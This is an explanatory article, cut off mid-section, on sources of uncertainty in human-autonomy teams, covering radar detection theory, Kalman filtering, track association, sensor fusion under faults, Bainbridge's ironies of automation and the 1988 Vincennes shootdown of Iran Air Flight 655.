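# Sources of Uncertainty in Human-Autonomy Teams: Noisy Sensors, Incomplete Data, Changing Environments and Human-Automation Interaction

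## What a human-autonomy team is and where its uncertainty comes from

A human-autonomy team is a group in which people share a task with at least one machine that can choose some of its own actions. For example, a drone might plan its own search of a valley while an operator judges what it finds. Armed forces want these teams because they keep soldiers out of danger and can speed up decisions. Those decisions can still go wrong because sensor readings are noisy, information is missing or old, the surroundings differ from what the designers expected, and people and machine misjudge each other.

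*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) defines uncertainty as a task performer's perceived inability to make accurate predictions. It attributes this inability to too little information about the problem and too little understanding of its structure. Because the definition covers only perceived uncertainty, it excludes crews that are confident but wrong. Engineers therefore also need measures that do not depend on how uncertain people feel.

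### Tools, automation and autonomy

Not everyone accepts that a machine can belong to a team. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a committee of US experts defines a team by interdependence, meaning that members have different roles and rely on each other's work. An infantry soldier's gun, helmet and map are tools, however much the soldier relies on them, because they have no role of their own and share no understanding of the task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected in 2021 that calling machines teammates may mislead users, and he preferred words such as "supertools" that make it clear the person is in control. The committee kept the team metaphor, arguing that armed forces already work with animals and that team members need not have equal authority. Interdependence is what matters for the study of uncertainty, because one side's errors become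 part of the evidence the other side relies on.

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, distinguished automated from autonomous systems in its *Summer Study on Autonomy*. An automated system follows fixed rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system can put together different courses of action and select among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, also include learning and adaptation as features of autonomy.

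*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses a pilot to illustrate the difference between automation and autonomy. She trusts her life to an autopilot and sets its heading much as she might choose a floor in a lift, but she would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of her trusted wingman. The autopilot does one predictable job that she can check, whereas she would have to rely on the drone for choices she cannot foresee.

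The distinction between automation and autonomy is not always clear in practice. Lyons and colleagues themselves place it "in the eye of the human beholder", since all machines run on deterministic algorithms. The National Academies committee cites space hardware that switches itself into a safe mode when it detects certain conditions as an example of high autonomy. By the Defense Science Board's wording, a fixed trigger like this is automation. The committee reasons that autonomy describes a function and not a whole machine, so one has to ask from whom the machine is independent, and to do what. The distinction affects how far existing evidence applies, because decades of research on how people monitor machines dealt with automation. Its findings probably apply to autonomous systems when the difficulty comes from supervising any machine, but this is less certain when the machine's behaviour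 changes as it learns.

### What makes a setting tactical

A tactical setting is a local, short-term operation, usually military, in which people make decisions within seconds to hours that are hard to undo. Strategy, by contrast, concerns the broad security goals of a nation or organisation. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a wider class of "high-stakes" systems, in which errors have severe consequences, uncertainty or time pressure is high, and supervisors have little chance to reverse a mistake. Both combat and air traffic control fit this description.

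In combat, an opponent adds to the uncertainty. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a fictional mission in which an uncrewed ground vehicle evacuates a casualty. The vehicle offers the commander several routes, which trade the casualty's welfare against tactical needs such as staying undetected. The commander notes that driving down a clear road is far simpler for the machine than getting past obstacles under threat from an active enemy. Unlike the weather, an enemy also creates uncertainty on purpose. For example, a missile crew that hears a drone may well drive under a bridge to hide.

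*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies of people working with AI. Military operations and emergency response made up substantial shares. However, the largest group consisted of general workplace and teamwork studies not tied to a particular industry, and games were also common, so applying the general findings to combat means extrapolating.

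### From a sensor reading to an action

In an invented example, a drone and its operator must examine 1,000 vehicles spread over a stretch of country. Ten of them are mobile missile launchers, which can fire and drive away within minutes. The rest are lorries, buses, tankers and farm machines, some close to a launcher in size and shape. The drone carries a camera and a radar, picks its own route and runs software that recommends which vehicles to treat as launchers. The operator, at a ground station, accepts or rejects each recommendation.

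The first step is sensing, in which the camera and radar turn light and echoes into numbers. This step introduces sensor noise, which is random error in a reading, so the same parked lorry gives slightly different values on every pass. The data can also be incomplete, since a launcher inside a barn gives no reading.

Software then joins the readings into tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. While trees hide a vehicle, the software can only extrapolate its track, and when two vehicles meet at a crossroads, it may swap their tracks. A dropped radio link creates similar uncertainty because the operator's screen then shows old positions.

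The next step is identification, in which a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, matches each track to a type of vehicle. Environmental uncertainty causes many of its problems at this step, because the examples came from particular places, seasons and kinds of weather. A vision model trained on sunny-day pictures may behave unexpectedly in cloud or fog, according to *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies of machines that link software to physical processes.

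A decision-support system is software that recommends an identification, target or plan for a person to accept or reject. It combines the match with other information, such as last week's sightings and the positions of friendly troops. If that information is out of date, a correct identification can still lead to a bad recommendation.

The operator then decides what to do, and interaction uncertainty arises because the operator and the software each lack information about the other. The operator does not know how often the software errs on vehicles like this one, and the software has no record of what the operator has heard over the radio or has stopped paying attention to. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists whether the person is relying on the machine too much or too little among the recurring unknowns.

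The last step is to act, either with a strike or a closer look. This takes time, during which the vehicle may move, and it changes the scene the sensors observe next.

Khan and colleagues describe a similar chain of five layers (perception, communication, computation, control and actuation), in which uncertainty from one layer passes into the layers after it. Their chain has no separate place for a person. Larwood and colleagues include one, building on a 2022 model in which human and machine each observe, orient, decide and act in their own loop, possibly at very different speeds. They look for failures where the loops exchange information.

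In one worked example, a fictional AI system recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller, who cannot make sense of a recommendation in the time available. Two possible causes are data at the edge of what the system was fit to handle and a sequence that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input. As a result, the controller may learn to ignore the system or may follow its recommendations without understanding them.

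The same thing could happen to the drone's operator. Suppose the software flags a vehicle whenever its confidence is above 50%, and radar noise moves that confidence back and forth between 49% and 51%, so the flag blinks on and off. After an hour of this, the operator may stop looking at the flags, and a small random sensor error will have caused a breakdown between person and machine. *UncerTax*, a classification of uncertainty in robots from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, labels sensor noise "isolated" and human interaction errors "cascading". The blinking flag suggests that whether sensor noise stays isolated depends on how the software uses the sensor's readings. If engineers keep the flag on until confidence has fallen well below 50%, a technique called hysteresis, the noise does stay isolated.

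### The fourfold list

Hagos and colleagues (November 2024) name all four sources in a single sentence under the heading "Uncertainty of Data", writing that uncertainty can come from noisy or incomplete sensor data, the environment and human-automation interaction. They add that data may be outdated, unrepresentative of the current situation, biased, or open to manipulation by an adversary. They do not explain how any of these problems arises or how it leads to worse decisions, and they offer only general remedies: good data, techniques that detect and reduce uncertainty, and robust design.

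The citation given for the list of four sources of uncertainty is *Exploration and Mapping with Autonomous Robot Teams* (Olson, Strom and colleagues, 2013), an account of a 2010 robot competition in Australia. That article contains no such list. It describes surroundings that are random and only partly observable, unreliable communications, and satellite navigation that an adversary can jam or spoof (feed with false signals). The grouping is therefore a convenient way to sort problems, but it doesn't rest on a study showing that there are four.

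The categories work well enough once each term is defined. Data are incomplete when information needed for a decision is absent, hidden, delayed or out of date, so the "outdated" data of Hagos and colleagues belong here. Environmental uncertainty is doubt about how weather, terrain, targets or an opponent will differ from what the designers built and tested the system for. Biased data mostly belong in this category, because a classifier trained on too narrow a set of examples is unprepared for cases outside that set. Interaction uncertainty is doubt by the human or the autonomous system about the other's knowledge, intentions and reliability.

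Manipulated data are the hardest source of uncertainty to classify. A spoofed satellite signal can give a position that is steady and complete but wrong, so neither noise nor gaps would reveal the error. Manipulation counts as environmental only because the opponent is part of the environment.

The categories overlap even when their meanings are fixed, so one wrong decision may well have several of the four sources behind it. Fog is an environmental source, but it also makes the camera's readings noisier and hides some vehicles altogether. If the software keeps reporting its usual high confidence, fog becomes an interaction problem too. Khan and colleagues describe a small drone set to hover at 10 metres while its barometer fluctuates and gusts push it up and down. The noise and the gusts both reach the controller as changes in one estimate of height. In their survey, 53 studies dealt with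 environmental uncertainty, and 18 of those also dealt with random variability and 12 with imperfect models.

### Randomness and ignorance

Engineers and statisticians also sort uncertainty by whether it can be reduced. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, is randomness that more data cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data or a better model can reduce. For example, no amount of data lets anyone predict the next throw of a fair die, but a thousand throws will show whether a die is loaded.

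Sensor noise is closest to the aleatoric end. Further study can't predict the error in the next radar reading, although averaging many readings gives a better estimate of where a parked lorry is. Incomplete data is at the epistemic end. A team may not know whether a barn holds a launcher, but someone can find out by opening the door. Environmental uncertainty can be either. Khan and colleagues describe changeable weather as aleatoric, but the uncertainty is epistemic where designers modelled the weather badly or tested too little in it.

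Interaction uncertainty is the hardest to classify. Simula labels human interaction errors aleatoric, or random. But an operator who has seen how the software performed on several hundred vehicles has a better idea of when to trust it, so part of the uncertainty must come from a lack of knowledge. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026), which concerns systems built from language models, treats interaction as a separate kind of uncertainty. Each party adapts to the other, so nobody can work out the result by studying either one alone.

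These classifications all depend on the choice of model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes this point about the distinction in general. If the drone's crew treats a launcher's movements as random, the uncertainty about its position an hour from now is aleatoric. If the crew accounts for the launcher's need for fuel and cover, some of that uncertainty turns out to have come from a lack of knowledge. The paper adds a third category for whatever the model leaves out. For example, software that sorts vehicles into known types has no type for a new enemy decoy, and its confidence scores may not indicate that one is present.

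The meaning of "epistemic uncertainty" also differs between fields. In machine learning, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), it usually means uncertainty about a model's internal settings after training, which more training data would reduce. This is much narrower than the meaning that includes a crew not knowing what is in the barn.

Software cannot cleanly report aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as separate figures either. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring uncertainty in language-model agents, cites tests in which aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates did, even though unfamiliarity is a textbook case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. It concludes that no exact split is possible.

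Even a rough split between ignorance and randomness helps a crew choose what to do next. The crew can reduce ignorance by making another pass, trying a different sensor or calling headquarters, but it has to handle randomness by setting a sensible threshold and allowing for some errors. The distinction is less useful in a tactical setting, where time is short. If a crew has ninety seconds to decide, it can no more remove uncertainty that would take an hour of watching to resolve than it can remove noise.

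### Terms for errors and confidence

A miss is a failure to report a real target, and a false alarm is a report of a target that isn't there. In the launcher case, a miss leaves a launcher free to fire, while a false alarm may lead to a strike on a fuel tanker and its driver. The base rate is the share of examined objects that are targets, here 10 in 1,000.

Reliability is how often a system's outputs are correct under stated conditions. Larwood and colleagues likewise define accuracy only for inputs from a given distribution, and they urge analysts to compare a system's training data with data from the place where it will work. They also distinguish precision, the share of vehicles labelled "launcher" that are launchers, from recall, the share of launchers that receive the label. False alarms lower precision and misses lower recall. A single reliability figure can hide both kinds of error,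 since software that labelled all 1,000 vehicles harmless would be right about nearly every one but would never find a launcher.

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. A well-calibrated system can still be unreliable. If it is right six times in ten and reports 60% confidence, the operator is warned to check its answers. A system that is right nine times in ten but reports 99% confidence in every answer is more reliable but worse calibrated, and an operator who believes the 99% will stop checking too soon.

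## Noisy sensors: radar, detection theory and tracking filters, 1940s to 1970s

The theory of noisy sensors grew out of wartime radar. A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up their echoes. On the simplest wartime display, the A-scope, the operator watched a line whose height showed how much energy was coming back from each distance. Electrons moving at random in the receiver's circuits always made the line jagged, so a distant aircraft appeared as one small peak among many.

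In *Threshold Signals*, Lawson and Uhlenbeck (1950) collected what the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had learned about this problem during the war. They distinguished noise from clutter, which is echoes from sources such as vegetation, the sea surface or metal strips used to jam radar. The two look similar on an A-scope, but noise is independent from one pulse to the next, whereas clutter is correlated because much of what reflected one pulse is still in place for the next. Averaging several pulses therefore removes noise faster than clutter.

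### Detection as a bet

Lawson and Uhlenbeck explained the effect of noise using a galvanometer, an instrument in which a tiny current turns a mirror. Heat makes the mirror jitter, which limits how small a current an observer can detect only when time is short. With unlimited time, the observer could find the mirror's average position as exactly as desired. An observer who has to answer after a few readings can only guess, and the probability of guessing right rises with the strength of the signal. Lawson and Uhlenbeck called the plot of this probability against signal strength the betting curve, and suggested defining the weakest detectable signal as the one that observers get right 90% of the time.

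The laboratory measured such curves with human observers. A weak echo appeared at one of six positions on an A-scope and moved at random about every three seconds, and the observer had to name its position. In theory, the signal power an observer needs falls with the square root of the number of observations, so an echo with half the power requires four times as many pulses. A machine can average some of the pulses before display, which helps because human memory is short. Lawson and Uhlenbeck therefore treated the observer as part of the receiving system and noted that engineers could sometimes model the limits of memory as an electrical filter.

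Averaging does not reduce systematic errors, such as a shift in a galvanometer's zero. Suppose a drone's rangefinder has a random error of about 5 m. Averaging twenty-five independent readings of a parked lorry reduces that error to about 1 m. If the rangefinder also reads 3 m too long every time, the average will be 3 m too long however many readings are taken, and the readings alone will not reveal the error.

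Random error in a radar's range measurements grows quickly with distance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Space Situational Awareness and Traffic Management* (Hilton, Cairola and colleagues, 2019), a study of tracking space debris, gives the standard radar equation, in which the ratio of echo power to noise power falls with the fourth power of distance. The random error in measured range varies inversely with the square root of that ratio, so doubling the distance to the target quadruples the error.

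The target also adds variation, because its echo depends on its size and shape and on the angle from which the radar sees it. *Performance test and verification of an off‐the‐shelf automated avian radar tracking system* gives an average reflecting area of about 0.01 square metres for a swan or an eagle and 1 to 3 square metres for a small aircraft, but the echo fluctuates around these averages. Swerling (1954), in *Probability of Detection for Fluctuating Targets*, worked out detection probabilities for several patterns of fluctuation. The pattern matters to a drone crew because if a launcher stands at an angle that reflects poorly, every pulse in a short burst will come back weak. Averaging the burst won't help much then, but another pass from a different direction might.

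### Sensitivity and threshold

According to Acoustics Today (2021), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed this kind of reasoning into a general theory, signal detection theory, in the 1950s. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) set out the basic problem in *The theory of signal detectability*. An observer receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it is noise or signal plus noise. They asked what method the observer should use and what receiver would carry it out.

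Lawson and Uhlenbeck had already described an "ideal observer" for the case in which a signal is present half the time. It compares the probability of the readings with a signal present to their probability without one, and answers "yes" if the first is larger. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Even this observer makes mistakes, because noise sometimes produces readings that are more probable when a signal is present.

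Detection theory separates two things that a count of errors combines. The first is sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), which measures how well the evidence separates targets from non-targets. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* defines it as the difference between the average reading with a signal and the average without one, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If software scores every vehicle for its resemblance to a launcher, and launchers average 3 points more than other vehicles with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, d′ is 3. If the noise doubles, raising the standard deviation to 2, d′ falls to 1.5.

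The decision threshold is the score above which the software raises an alarm. Moving it changes the mix of errors but not d′. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, illustrate this with a food taster picking out slightly rancid samples. The taster identifies 68% of the rancid samples and wrongly calls 30% of the good ones rancid. Encouraging the taster to report rancidity more readily raises both percentages and discouraging it lowers them, so the results move along a single curve, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Only a stronger taste moves the results to a better curve, where the taster might catch 80% of the rancid samples with the same 30% false-alarm rate.

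### Rare targets and false alarms

According to Wichchukit and O'Mahony, a judge with a d′ of 3 who compares one target with one non-target picks the right one 98% of the time, and a judge with a d′ of 1.5 does so 86% of the time. The drone in the launcher example has a harder task because it faces 990 harmless vehicles and only 10 launchers.

If the threshold is midway between the two averages, 1.5 standard deviations from each, the normal curve gives a detection rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. The software then finds about 9 of the 10 launchers, but it also flags 66 of the 990 lorries, buses and tankers. Only 12% of the roughly 75 alarms are real. If the noise doubles and the threshold stays the same, the software finds 77% of the launchers and flags 23% of the other vehicles, so only about 8 of 232 alarms, or 3%, are real.

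Noise can double relative to the signal even when the equipment is working properly. Landy notes that d′ is the square root of the power ratio that engineers use. Combined with the radar equation, this means that a radar whose only noise comes from its own receiver loses half its d′ when the target is 41% further away, for example at 14 km instead of 10 km.

A stricter threshold gets rid of most false alarms at the price of more misses. How strict it should be depends on the base rate and on the cost of each kind of error. In Landy's derivation, the best threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average non-target, is

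threshold = d′/2 + ln(r)/d′

where ln is the natural logarithm and r is the number of non-targets per target multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. With 99 harmless vehicles per launcher, the second term disappears only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The midway threshold therefore contains a judgement about costs, whether or not anybody meant to make one. The figures for other judgements follow from the same formula.

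| d′ | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Launchers found (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 times | 9.3 | 66 | 12% |
| 3 | 10 times | 7.7 | 12 | 40% |
| 3 | equal | 4.9 | 1 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 99 times | 7.7 | 224 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 10 times | 2.2 | 11 | 16% |
| 1.5 | equal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 60% |

In the two rows where a miss is ten times as bad, the two sensors raise nearly the same number of false alarms, but the noisier one finds 2 launchers instead of nearly 8. If a commander insists on few false alarms, the extra noise keeps more launchers from appearing on the screen. In the last row, the software makes the fewest total errors by flagging almost nothing.

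Whether people set thresholds well is less clear. In *The human use of information*, Tanner and Swets (1954) reported two experiments in which observers came close to the rule that maximises expected gain, though they knew exactly what signal to look for. Landy points to later evidence that people choose thresholds badly when targets are very rare or very common. Airport baggage screeners face this problem because bombs are rare enough to justify a strict threshold, yet missing one does such harm that the threshold should be lenient. The launcher crew faces much the same problem, which is a reason to work out the threshold before the mission.

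The crew can also take a second look at the 75 vehicles the software has flagged, of which 12% are launchers, compared with 1% of the original candidates. If the second look has a d′ of 3, a midway threshold and errors unrelated to the first, it keeps 8.7 of the launchers and only 4.4 of the 66 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the remaining alarms are real. This large gain depends on the errors being unrelated, but a tanker that looked like a launcher in one image will probably look like one again if the same camera views it from the same angle.

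### The Kalman filter

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published the standard method for updating a track. A Kalman filter alternates between predicting the next position and correcting that prediction with a new reading, weighting the prediction and the reading by how uncertain each is.

Take a single position along a road. The filter predicts that a vehicle is at the 500 m mark, with a variance of 100, meaning a typical error of 10 m (variance is the square of the standard deviation). A sensor with a variance of 25, or a typical error of 5 m, gives a reading of 520 m. The filter calculates a gain, the share of the gap between prediction and reading by which it will move:

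gain = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

The estimate moves 80% of the way from the prediction to the reading, to 516 m. Its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 100 = 20, which gives a typical error of about 4.5 m, smaller than that of either the prediction or the reading alone. As the vehicle drives on, its unpredictable movements increase the variance until the next reading. If they add 80, the variance returns to 100 and the cycle repeats.

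The weakness of this basic filter is that it calculates its stated error entirely from the variances engineers gave it, without using the 520 m reading. If they gave the wrong variance for the sensor, the stated error is wrong too.

Suppose that vibration has damaged the sensor and its true variance is 400, a typical error of 20 m. The filter still uses 25, still applies a gain of 0.8 and still reports an error of 4.5 m. The real variance combines what remains of the prediction's error with what the filter has taken from the sensor:

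0.2² × 100 + 0.8² × 400 = 260

The typical error is therefore about 16 m. The filter began with an error of 10 m, so ignoring the reading would have given a smaller error. With the correct variance, the gain would have been 0.2 and the error about 9 m, so the noisy sensor was still worth using, but only with a small weight.

More readings reduce the true error, but the filter still understates it. If the vehicle is parked and the filter takes ten readings, the true error falls to about 6 m, while the filter reports 1.6 m. An operator who used that figure to judge whether the vehicle was clear of a house 5 m away would be too confident in the answer.

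Engineers can test for the problem. Hilton and colleagues simulated many observations with known true positions and divided each squared error by the tracking model's variance. The result should average 3 for a position in three dimensions and 1 for the single coordinate in the example. The damaged sensor gives 260/20, or 13.

The filter can compare each reading with its prediction, even though nobody in the field knows the true position. The differences should have a variance of 125, but the damaged sensor raises it to 500, which should become obvious after a few dozen readings. The software can then increase the sensor noise value it uses. This check won't catch the rangefinder that always reads 3 m too long, because the filter's estimate soon shifts by 3 m too, and its predictions then match the readings.

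### Readings on the wrong track

The filter treats each reading as coming from the vehicle it is tracking. When several vehicles are close together, the software must first match each reading to a track, a step engineers call data association. Hilton and colleagues list data association among the tasks that depend on realistic estimates of uncertainty.

Most systems first set a gate, a region around the predicted position, and reject readings that fall outside it. In the Kalman example, readings should scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 11 m. A gate extending three standard deviations, or 34 m, on each side rejects only about 3 in 1,000 of the vehicle's own readings. With the damaged sensor, the actual standard deviation is 22 m, and the same gate rejects about 13 in 100. Software that starts a new track for each rejected reading may then show two vehicles where there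 is one. A wider gate avoids this but accepts readings from neighbouring objects.

When more than one reading falls inside the gate, the software has to decide which reading belongs to which vehicle. Suppose a launcher and a lorry stop 20 m apart on a road, and the software has predicted both positions correctly. It matches two new readings to the vehicles by their order along the road. With a typical sensor error of 5 m, noise reverses the order of the readings about once in 400 tries, and the software mismatches them. With an error of 20 m, this happens nearly one time in four.

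Unlike ordinary noise, a mistake at this step may persist despite later readings. If the software swaps the vehicles and they then drive off in different directions, each track continues smoothly and its position error stays small. But the lorry is now labelled "launcher", and each new reading refines the estimate of the lorry's position, so an operator who looks only at the stated position error has no warning of the swap.

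In the 1970s, engineers developed two main ways to avoid committing too early to one pairing of readings with tracks. One, which Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse published in 1975, updates a track with a weighted mixture of all the readings inside its gate. The other, Donald Reid's multiple-hypothesis tracking of 1979, keeps several possible pairings and drops the poor ones as more readings come in. Reid's method suits the crossroads example well because the vehicles' later speed or shape may show which is which. It also takes a lot of computation. Ten vehicles and ten readings can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways from a single scan, so the software has to discard most pairings early and sometimes discards the right one. When it cannot tell which vehicle is which, the useful output for the crew is a warning that the two identities are in doubt.

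### Sensors that share errors

Adding a second sensor is the obvious remedy for noise. If two sensors each have a variance of 25 and their errors are independent, the average of their readings has a variance of 12.5, and the typical error drops from 5 m to 3.5 m. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, meaning that they mostly err in the same direction at the same time, the variance of the average is

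(25 + 25 + 2 × 0.8 × 25) / 4 = 22.5

and the typical error is 4.7 m. The second sensor has added very little. Fusion software that treats the two as independent will nevertheless report 3.5 m.

A correlation this high can easily arise. Two sensors on one drone both measure a vehicle's position relative to the drone, so any error in the drone's own position affects both measurements. Similarly, Hilton and colleagues note that a ground radar observes from an accurately surveyed site, while a sensor on a satellite adds the satellite's navigation error to its tracking error. If the drone's position has an error variance of 20 and each sensor adds 5 of its own, the correlation is 0.8. Adding more sensors to the same drone cannot bring the variance of the combined estimate below 20. With ten sensors it would be 20.5, but software that assumed independent errors would calculate 2.5.

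The same false certainty appears when one observation arrives by two routes. Suppose a drone reports a vehicle to headquarters, which passes the report to a second drone. If the second drone sends the report back to the first as if it were a new observation, the first drone's software counts its own reading twice.

If engineers know the size of the shared error, they can include it in the calculation. If they don't, they can use a cautious rule called covariance intersection, which avoids overstating the precision the inputs support, however correlated their errors are. For the two sensors above, it would keep the variance at 25. This wastes information if the sensors are independent, but that seems reasonable when overstating the precision of a position could lead to a strike. The better remedy is a sensor whose errors have a different cause, such as a camera at a surveyed position on the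 ground.

### Learned detectors with faulty sensors, 2025 and 2026

In the classical filter, engineers specify the weight of each sensor's variance. Many current systems instead use neural networks that learn from examples how to combine sensors. Most public tests of these networks come from self-driving cars, which find vehicles and pedestrians with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Drone crews deal with different targets and distances, but they also need to know what happens when one input becomes unreliable.

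The clearest result is that networks cope better with noisy data when they have trained on it. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tested networks that combine a car's camera with lists of objects received by radio. The researchers added random errors to the position and orientation of single objects and of whole frames, so some errors were shared between objects. They measured performance with the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a network finds with how accurately it describes them. At high noise, a network trained only on perfect radio data fell to 0.02, close to total failure, even though its camera still worked. Networks trained with noise mostly scored near or above the camera alone.

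The first network learned a flaw like the Kalman filter's. Its training data contained no radio errors, so it never learned to give the radio data less than full weight. In the same study, a camera and radar network trained with low noise still scored 0.49 under the heaviest noise. However, the test noise was of the same general kind as the training noise, and good results with random errors are only weak evidence that a network can handle a sensor that freezes or is always wrong by the same amount.

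Other tests remove a sensor partly or completely. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) tested a widely used camera and lidar network with 0 to 90% of the lidar data blocked, and separately with the camera blocked. In both cases the unblocked sensor made up for part of the loss, though the network had more trouble with distant objects when the lidar was blocked. *Boosting Instance Awareness via Cross-View Correlation with 4D Radar and Camera* (2026) switched off the camera or the radar entirely. Its network, SIFormer, kept working well on radar alone, while a rival that combined the same two sensors in a more complex way did poorly.

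The broadest comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), applied eight kinds of disturbance to camera images and three to radar data, across five network designs and two tasks, object detection and depth estimation. Having two sensors did not in itself make the networks robust. Even moderate camera disturbances severely reduced performance on both tasks, while radar disturbances did less harm, particularly to detection.

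The study attributes the difference to designs that rely mainly on the camera and use filtering to limit the influence of bad radar data. This probably also explains why the camera and lidar network was less affected by a blocked camera, since lidar measures shape and distance much more densely than most radars do. A small loss from radar faults may therefore mean that the network hardly uses its radar, in which case even a working radar is a poor substitute for a failed camera.

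*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module that lets an existing camera and lidar network handle a missing or corrupted sensor. It outperformed earlier designs on MultiCorrupt, a set of deliberately damaged driving data. According to *SARFusion* (2026), many such methods prepare a network only for faults that its designers listed in advance, or for the failure of a whole sensor. Because a partly blocked lidar may still give good data on some vehicles but not others, SARFusion estimates how reliable each sensor is across the scene, combines this with evidence about each object, and then chooses camera, lidar or both for that object.

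The camera and radar comparison also recommends checking the sensors against each other and switching to the working one when the other fails. Checking them against each other resembles the comparison of readings with predictions in a Kalman filter, and it has a similar weakness, because sensors that share an error will agree. With only two sensors, a disagreement also does not show which one is wrong, unless something else, such as the vehicle's earlier track, favours one.

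A drone that loses its radar and continues on its camera alone will usually have a lower d′. The alarm threshold chosen for both sensors will then produce more false alarms, more misses or both, so the software needs a separate threshold for each combination of working sensors.

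## Human-automation interaction: air defence accidents and laboratory studies, 1983 to 2014

After a detector raises an alarm, someone has to decide how to respond, and that person can make mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make the operator's problems worse, although many designers have concluded that leaving less to the operator reduces errors. She was writing about control rooms in process industries such as power generation, but air defence crews later had many of the same difficulties, with far less time to recover.

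### What automation leaves for people to do

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. According to Bainbridge, this usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. In the launcher example, the software would deal with lorries parked in the open, and the operator would have fewer shapes to judge but the hardest ones, those half hidden under trees.

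Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshot and had to correct themselves. An expert who has only watched for months may control the plant like a beginner. This loss of skill matters most at takeover, because something has usually gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions.

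The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge describes operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over at once has very little information to act on. In air defence, the whole event may last less than ten minutes.

Watching an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making them write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

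Her most serious objection is that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check each decision as it happens. And if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it.

Bainbridge suggested regular hands-on control, simulator practice, and computers that work in a way and at a speed people can follow, though each remedy has a drawback. In one study she cites, a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She also concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice on the job.

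### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. The fullest official account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, was judging his own navy and did not have the airliner's flight recorder. But his team had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew reported.

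Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes when Flight 655 took off at 10:17 local time from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and headed towards the ship.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just after take-off | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
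| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters it intends to fire at 20 miles; someone calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 14 | 12,000 | Reports reach the captain that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
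| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits the airliner |

The sensors were working well. They showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor, and its transponder, a radio device that answers identification queries, gave the civilian code 6760 throughout. The crew classified the aircraft as a fighter themselves, as Aegis could not recognise aircraft types.

The F-14 label began with a real signal that the identification operator matched to the wrong aircraft. On a separate indicator, he saw military code 1100, which US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area from which the indicator received replies stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the track. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, since the weather that day was carrying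 signals unusually far. Aegis itself never attached the code to the airliner's track.

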